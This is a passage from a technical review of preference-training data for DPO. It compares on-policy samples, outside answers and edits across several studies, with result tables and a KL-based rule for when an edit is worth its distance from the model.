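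Yan and colleagues conclude that any off-policy data makes DPO worse. On MATH, the 33B model did almost as well when trained on the data set's solutions as when trained on its own, and the difference was well within sampling error. But on the other test its accuracy fell by more than seven points, a drop that testing only on problems like those in training would have missed.

The results for the 13B model are harder to interpret because its supposedly on-policy data came from the 33B model. Yan and colleagues argue that the two models have nearly the same output distribution. However, the 33B model's preferred solutions had an average log probability of −0.36 per token under the 33B model and −0.92 under the 13B model. The 13B model's best results therefore came from training on text from a stronger related model, which is partly evidence that quality matters.

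The measurements also don't suggest that displacement of the preferred response was the cause. When data-set solutions were paired with the 33B model's own errors, the average log probability of the preferred solutions rose from −1.43 to −1.27 per token. Of the four designs, only the one that worked best made the preferred solutions less likely. A more plausible cause is that the data set's solutions were written in a very different style from the model's errors, so DPO rewarded style as well as correctness.

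### Quality among outside answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, make the strongest experimental case for quality. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected five answers from other sources and ranked them with a reward model. They then varied the preferred and rejected answers separately and measured the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 12.7% before DPO.

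| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Second worst | 34.5% |
| Best | Middle | 34.2% |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Middle | Worst | 26.7% |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the preferred answer moved the result by more than ten points, compared with three for changing the rejected answer. In another experiment, keeping the preferred answers the same and widening the quality gap with worse rejected answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Using better preferred answers with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

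All these answers came from outside the model, so the experiment shows how much quality matters among outside answers, but not that origin is unimportant. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good preferred answers and from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. A small amount of the model's own text was quite valuable, but it did not make up for poor preferred answers.

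Their theory describes the policy that DPO reaches when preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the rejected responses come from π_ref and β = 1, DPO reproduces π_w, the distribution of preferred responses, exactly. At β = 0.1, the ratio of π_w to π_ref is raised to the tenth power, so DPO exaggerates whatever distinguishes the preferred responses. This includes a better author's irrelevant habits, which could explain why unrelated answers do harm. The formula is only a rough guide for edits, because an edit depends on its draft.

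Another of their results applies more directly to edits. While β times the margin is small, DPO gives every pair a weight of about one half. If the rejected responses are sampled from the current policy, their gradients then average to zero, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. This leaves the gradient of fine-tuning on the preferred responses, plus a small KL penalty. In a test on UltraFeedback, DPO with fresh rejected responses reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning on the preferred ones.

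Pan and colleagues assume that the two responses in a pair are independent, but the fine-tuning part of the gradient doesn't depend on that assumption. At the first step of DPO on edits of the model's own drafts, the average update therefore differs from that of fine-tuning on the edits only in size. Subtracting the draft's gradient changes only the noise in the update. Much of this noise cancels when an edit keeps most of the draft, whereas an answer written from scratch adds more. This favors small edits, though the argument weakens once the policy has moved away from the one that wrote the drafts.

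The three-wording example also shows why a project should edit many different drafts. Only one wording was rejected, so the probability it lost went to the others. If the drafts had included those others as often as the model used them, and editors had corrected them all, DPO would have pushed against every one.

### How good the model already is

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on pairs of the model's own answers with training on pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model. Each pair was the best and worst of five sampled answers, as scored by a reward model. Mistral-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model with little training beyond basic instruction-following, had a significantly higher win rate with the larger model's answers. Two models that had already been through extensive post-training did better with their own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.1% on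 AlpacaEval 2 with its own answers, against 46.9% with the larger model's, and Gemma-2-9B-it reached 68.4%, against 65.8%.

The choice of outside model mattered more than these small differences suggest. With answers from Athene-70B, another large model, Gemma reached only 57.2%.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, found that either kind of data can work better for the same starting model. They compared four training methods, including DPO and their own QRPO, which trains each response towards a target based on how its reward ranks among those of the model's usual answers. The training pairs were the data set's answers, the best and worst of six samples from the model, or random pairs of the model's samples. They tested each kind of pair with and without first fine-tuning the model on the data set's preferred answers, for six settings in total.

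The table shows the average reward of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Magpie-Air, a data set of answers from a stronger model. The starting model scored 0.152.

| Training pairs | DPO | DPO after fine-tuning | QRPO | QRPO after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's answers | 0.190 | 0.194 | 0.188 | 0.197 |
| Own samples, best and worst | 0.176 | 0.190 | 0.179 | 0.185 |
| Own samples, random pairs | 0.180 | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.179 |

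With Magpie-Air, the stronger model's answers gave better results than the model's own samples in every column. Fine-tuning on those answers before DPO removed most of the difference, presumably because it improved the model's own samples. UltraFeedback's answers were worse than the model's own, and most methods did best there with the model's own samples. Fine-tuning alone raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 18.1% to 23.0% when done on Magpie-Air, and lowered it from 18.1% to 9.8% when done on UltraFeedback.

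The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. With QRPO at β = 0.1, training on the model's own samples gave better results than training on the stronger model's answers. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's answers gave the best results overall. This is expected from the KL objective, because a large β heavily penalizes moving toward unfamiliar answers. Matrenok and colleagues warn that such a small β may work for a narrow task and still damage abilities that nobody tests.

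The next table compares DPO's results with outside preferred responses and with the model's own. It uses direct DPO without a fine-tuning stage.

| Study | Model | Outside responses | Result compared with own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Revisions | 3.5 and 0.2 points lower |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Unrelated stronger answers | 9.0 and 8.3 points lower |
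| Yan and colleagues | Baichuan2-33B | Data-set solutions | 0.7 points lower on MATH, 8.0 on SuperCLUE-Math |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Larger model's answers | 1.2 points lower |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-it | Larger model's answers | 2.6 points lower |
| Matrenok and colleagues | Llama 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | Stronger model's answers | Reward gain about a third larger |

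For plain DPO on a model that already has good post-training, the model's own samples are the safer choice. Outside answers are more useful when their author is much stronger than the model. Only the first row tests edits, and their disadvantage there is smaller and less consistent than that of unrelated answers by the same author.

### Bringing better text closer

The most direct way to reduce an edit's distance is to change less. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues instructed GPT-4 Turbo to copy everything that needed no correction, but also to make the answer clearer and more engaging, which invites embellishments such as the praise of Paris as a culinary capital. An instruction to correct only errors would probably produce closer pairs, though they did not test one.

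*InCo-DPO* has the trained model write most of the better answer. A larger model supplies only the first two to eight tokens, which come from its own answer and not from a correction of the trained model's draft, and the trained model continues from there. In one example, the trained model had declined to describe a specific event, but after the opening "A few years ago" it described one in detail. The reward model scored the second answer higher, although it would be an improvement only if the event was real.

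Wang and colleagues also had the trained model rewrite the larger model's whole answer in its own words. They measured closeness to the model with a score based on token probabilities, which is usually above 0.9 for a model's own text. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B-it with DPO, including scores on Arena-Hard, a second chat benchmark.

| Source of the pairs | Reward | Closeness | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
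|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own samples | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Larger model's answers | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Own rewriting of those answers | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |
| Larger model's opening, own continuation | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |

Starting a response with a few foreign tokens gave most of the increase in reward and hardly reduced closeness to the model. Longer openings raised the reward only slightly more, and the best results came from openings of two to ten tokens. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues tuned its learning rate and opening length but used recommended settings for training on the model's own samples. The closeness score is also averaged over the whole response, so it barely reflects how surprising the opening was.

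An opening can change an answer's tone or approach, but it can't correct a mistake made partway through. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite order. The student model being trained starts a programming task, and a stronger expert model takes over after a random number of steps, up to 30. In one example, the student failed to find a bug in 29 steps, and the expert then found and fixed it.

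The reason for this design is that an agent's mistakes accumulate. A student that has learned only from complete expert attempts never sees how to recover from its own errors. The measured difference between student and expert histories grew as attempts went on, even for students that had learned to imitate the expert.

They kept only attempts that passed all the tests for the repaired program, then fine-tuned the student on the expert's steps, leaving the student's own steps out of the loss. The 32-billion-parameter student learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows how many of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified it solved.

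| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert attempts | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 complete expert attempts | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 complete expert attempts | 40.0% |
| The same mixture, with the student's steps in the loss | 31.8% |
| The same mixture, without removing repetitive attempts | 36.4% |

Training on about 1,900 attempts that included takeovers worked better than training on 3,000 complete expert attempts, though the difference is only 15 problems. Training on the student's own successful attempts alone severely reduced its performance. This is strong evidence against the rule that on-policy text is always better to learn from. In this experiment, the student benefited from imitating the expert's text and from having its own text as context.

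Removing repetitive attempts mattered even though they had all passed the tests. Lauffer and colleagues dropped any attempt in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or issued at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. This removed only 3.6% of the attempts for the 32B student.

These experiments used fine-tuning, so they don't show how DPO would perform on the same data. DPO would have one advantage, because the student's steps before the takeover would appear in both responses and cancel in the margin. But everything after the takeover would differ, as with an answer written from scratch, so DPO could again teach the student to prefer the expert's irrelevant habits.

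### When an edit is worth its distance

The KL-regularised objective gives a way to compare an edit with the model's own best answers. Suppose the reference policy makes a change with probability s, and the change adds Δ to the reward. If the reward without the change is zero, the highest possible value of the objective is

$$G=\beta\log\big(1-s+s\,e^{\Delta/\beta}\big)$$

When Δ is well above β log(1/s), this is approximately

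$$G\approx\Delta-\beta\log\frac{1}{s}$$

The edit's net value is its improvement in reward, Δ, minus β times its surprisal. If Δ is well below β times the surprisal, G is close to zero and the optimal policy assigns the edit little probability.

The alternative is to sample n answers and keep the best. Roughly speaking, this is an answer of a quality the model reaches once in n attempts, so its surprisal is log n. If both improvements exceed their costs, the edit is the better choice when

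$$\Delta_{\mathrm{edit}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{own}}>\beta\,\Big(\log\frac{1}{s}-\log n\Big)$$

The table applies this to the four edits from earlier sections, comparing each with the best of eight of the model's own samples. The last two columns give the share of people who would have to prefer the edit to that sample.

| Edit | Surprisal (nats) | Needed at β = 0.1 | Needed at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
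| One likely digit | 1.2 | 48% | 50% |
| New style, used in one answer in 50 | 3.9 | 55% | 50% |
| New style, used in one answer in a billion | 20.7 | 87% | 55% |
| Five rare tokens | 57.6 | 99.6% | 64% |

The corrected digit is worth using even if it is no better than the best sample, because the model would have written it fairly often. At β = 0.1, the edit with five rare tokens is worth its distance from the model only if almost everyone prefers it, which is plausible if it corrects a dangerous factual error that all eight samples share.

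The same test applies to each change within an edit. Suppose the model would add a sentence of praise in one answer in a thousand. At β = 0.1 the penalty for adding it is 0.69, so readers would have to prefer the answer with the praise by two to one to justify the change. The penalty for correcting a number in the same answer may be only 0.12. If an editor makes both changes, the whole edit can fail the test even though the correction alone would pass.

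The calculation also explains why an edit can lose value as models improve. The model's own samples get better, so the edit's advantage over them shrinks, but the edit may be just as unlikely under the model as before. This probably happened to the old translation corrections in Amazon's data, which were mostly worse than the new model's own output.

The rule describes the best policy, which training may not reach. DPO often stops making progress on a surprising edit before the model uses it, so the requirement in practice is higher than the table suggests. APO-zero, or fine-tuning on the edits first, can bring the practical requirement closer to the theoretical one.

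Developers can estimate both the quality of the edits and their closeness to the model before training. Raters can compare a few hundred edits with the best of eight fresh samples from the model, and developers can count how often the model already makes the same kind of change. If raters hardly prefer the edits, the model's own samples are cheaper and safer. If raters strongly prefer the edits and the model almost never makes that kind of change, more sampling is unlikely to produce the same improvement.
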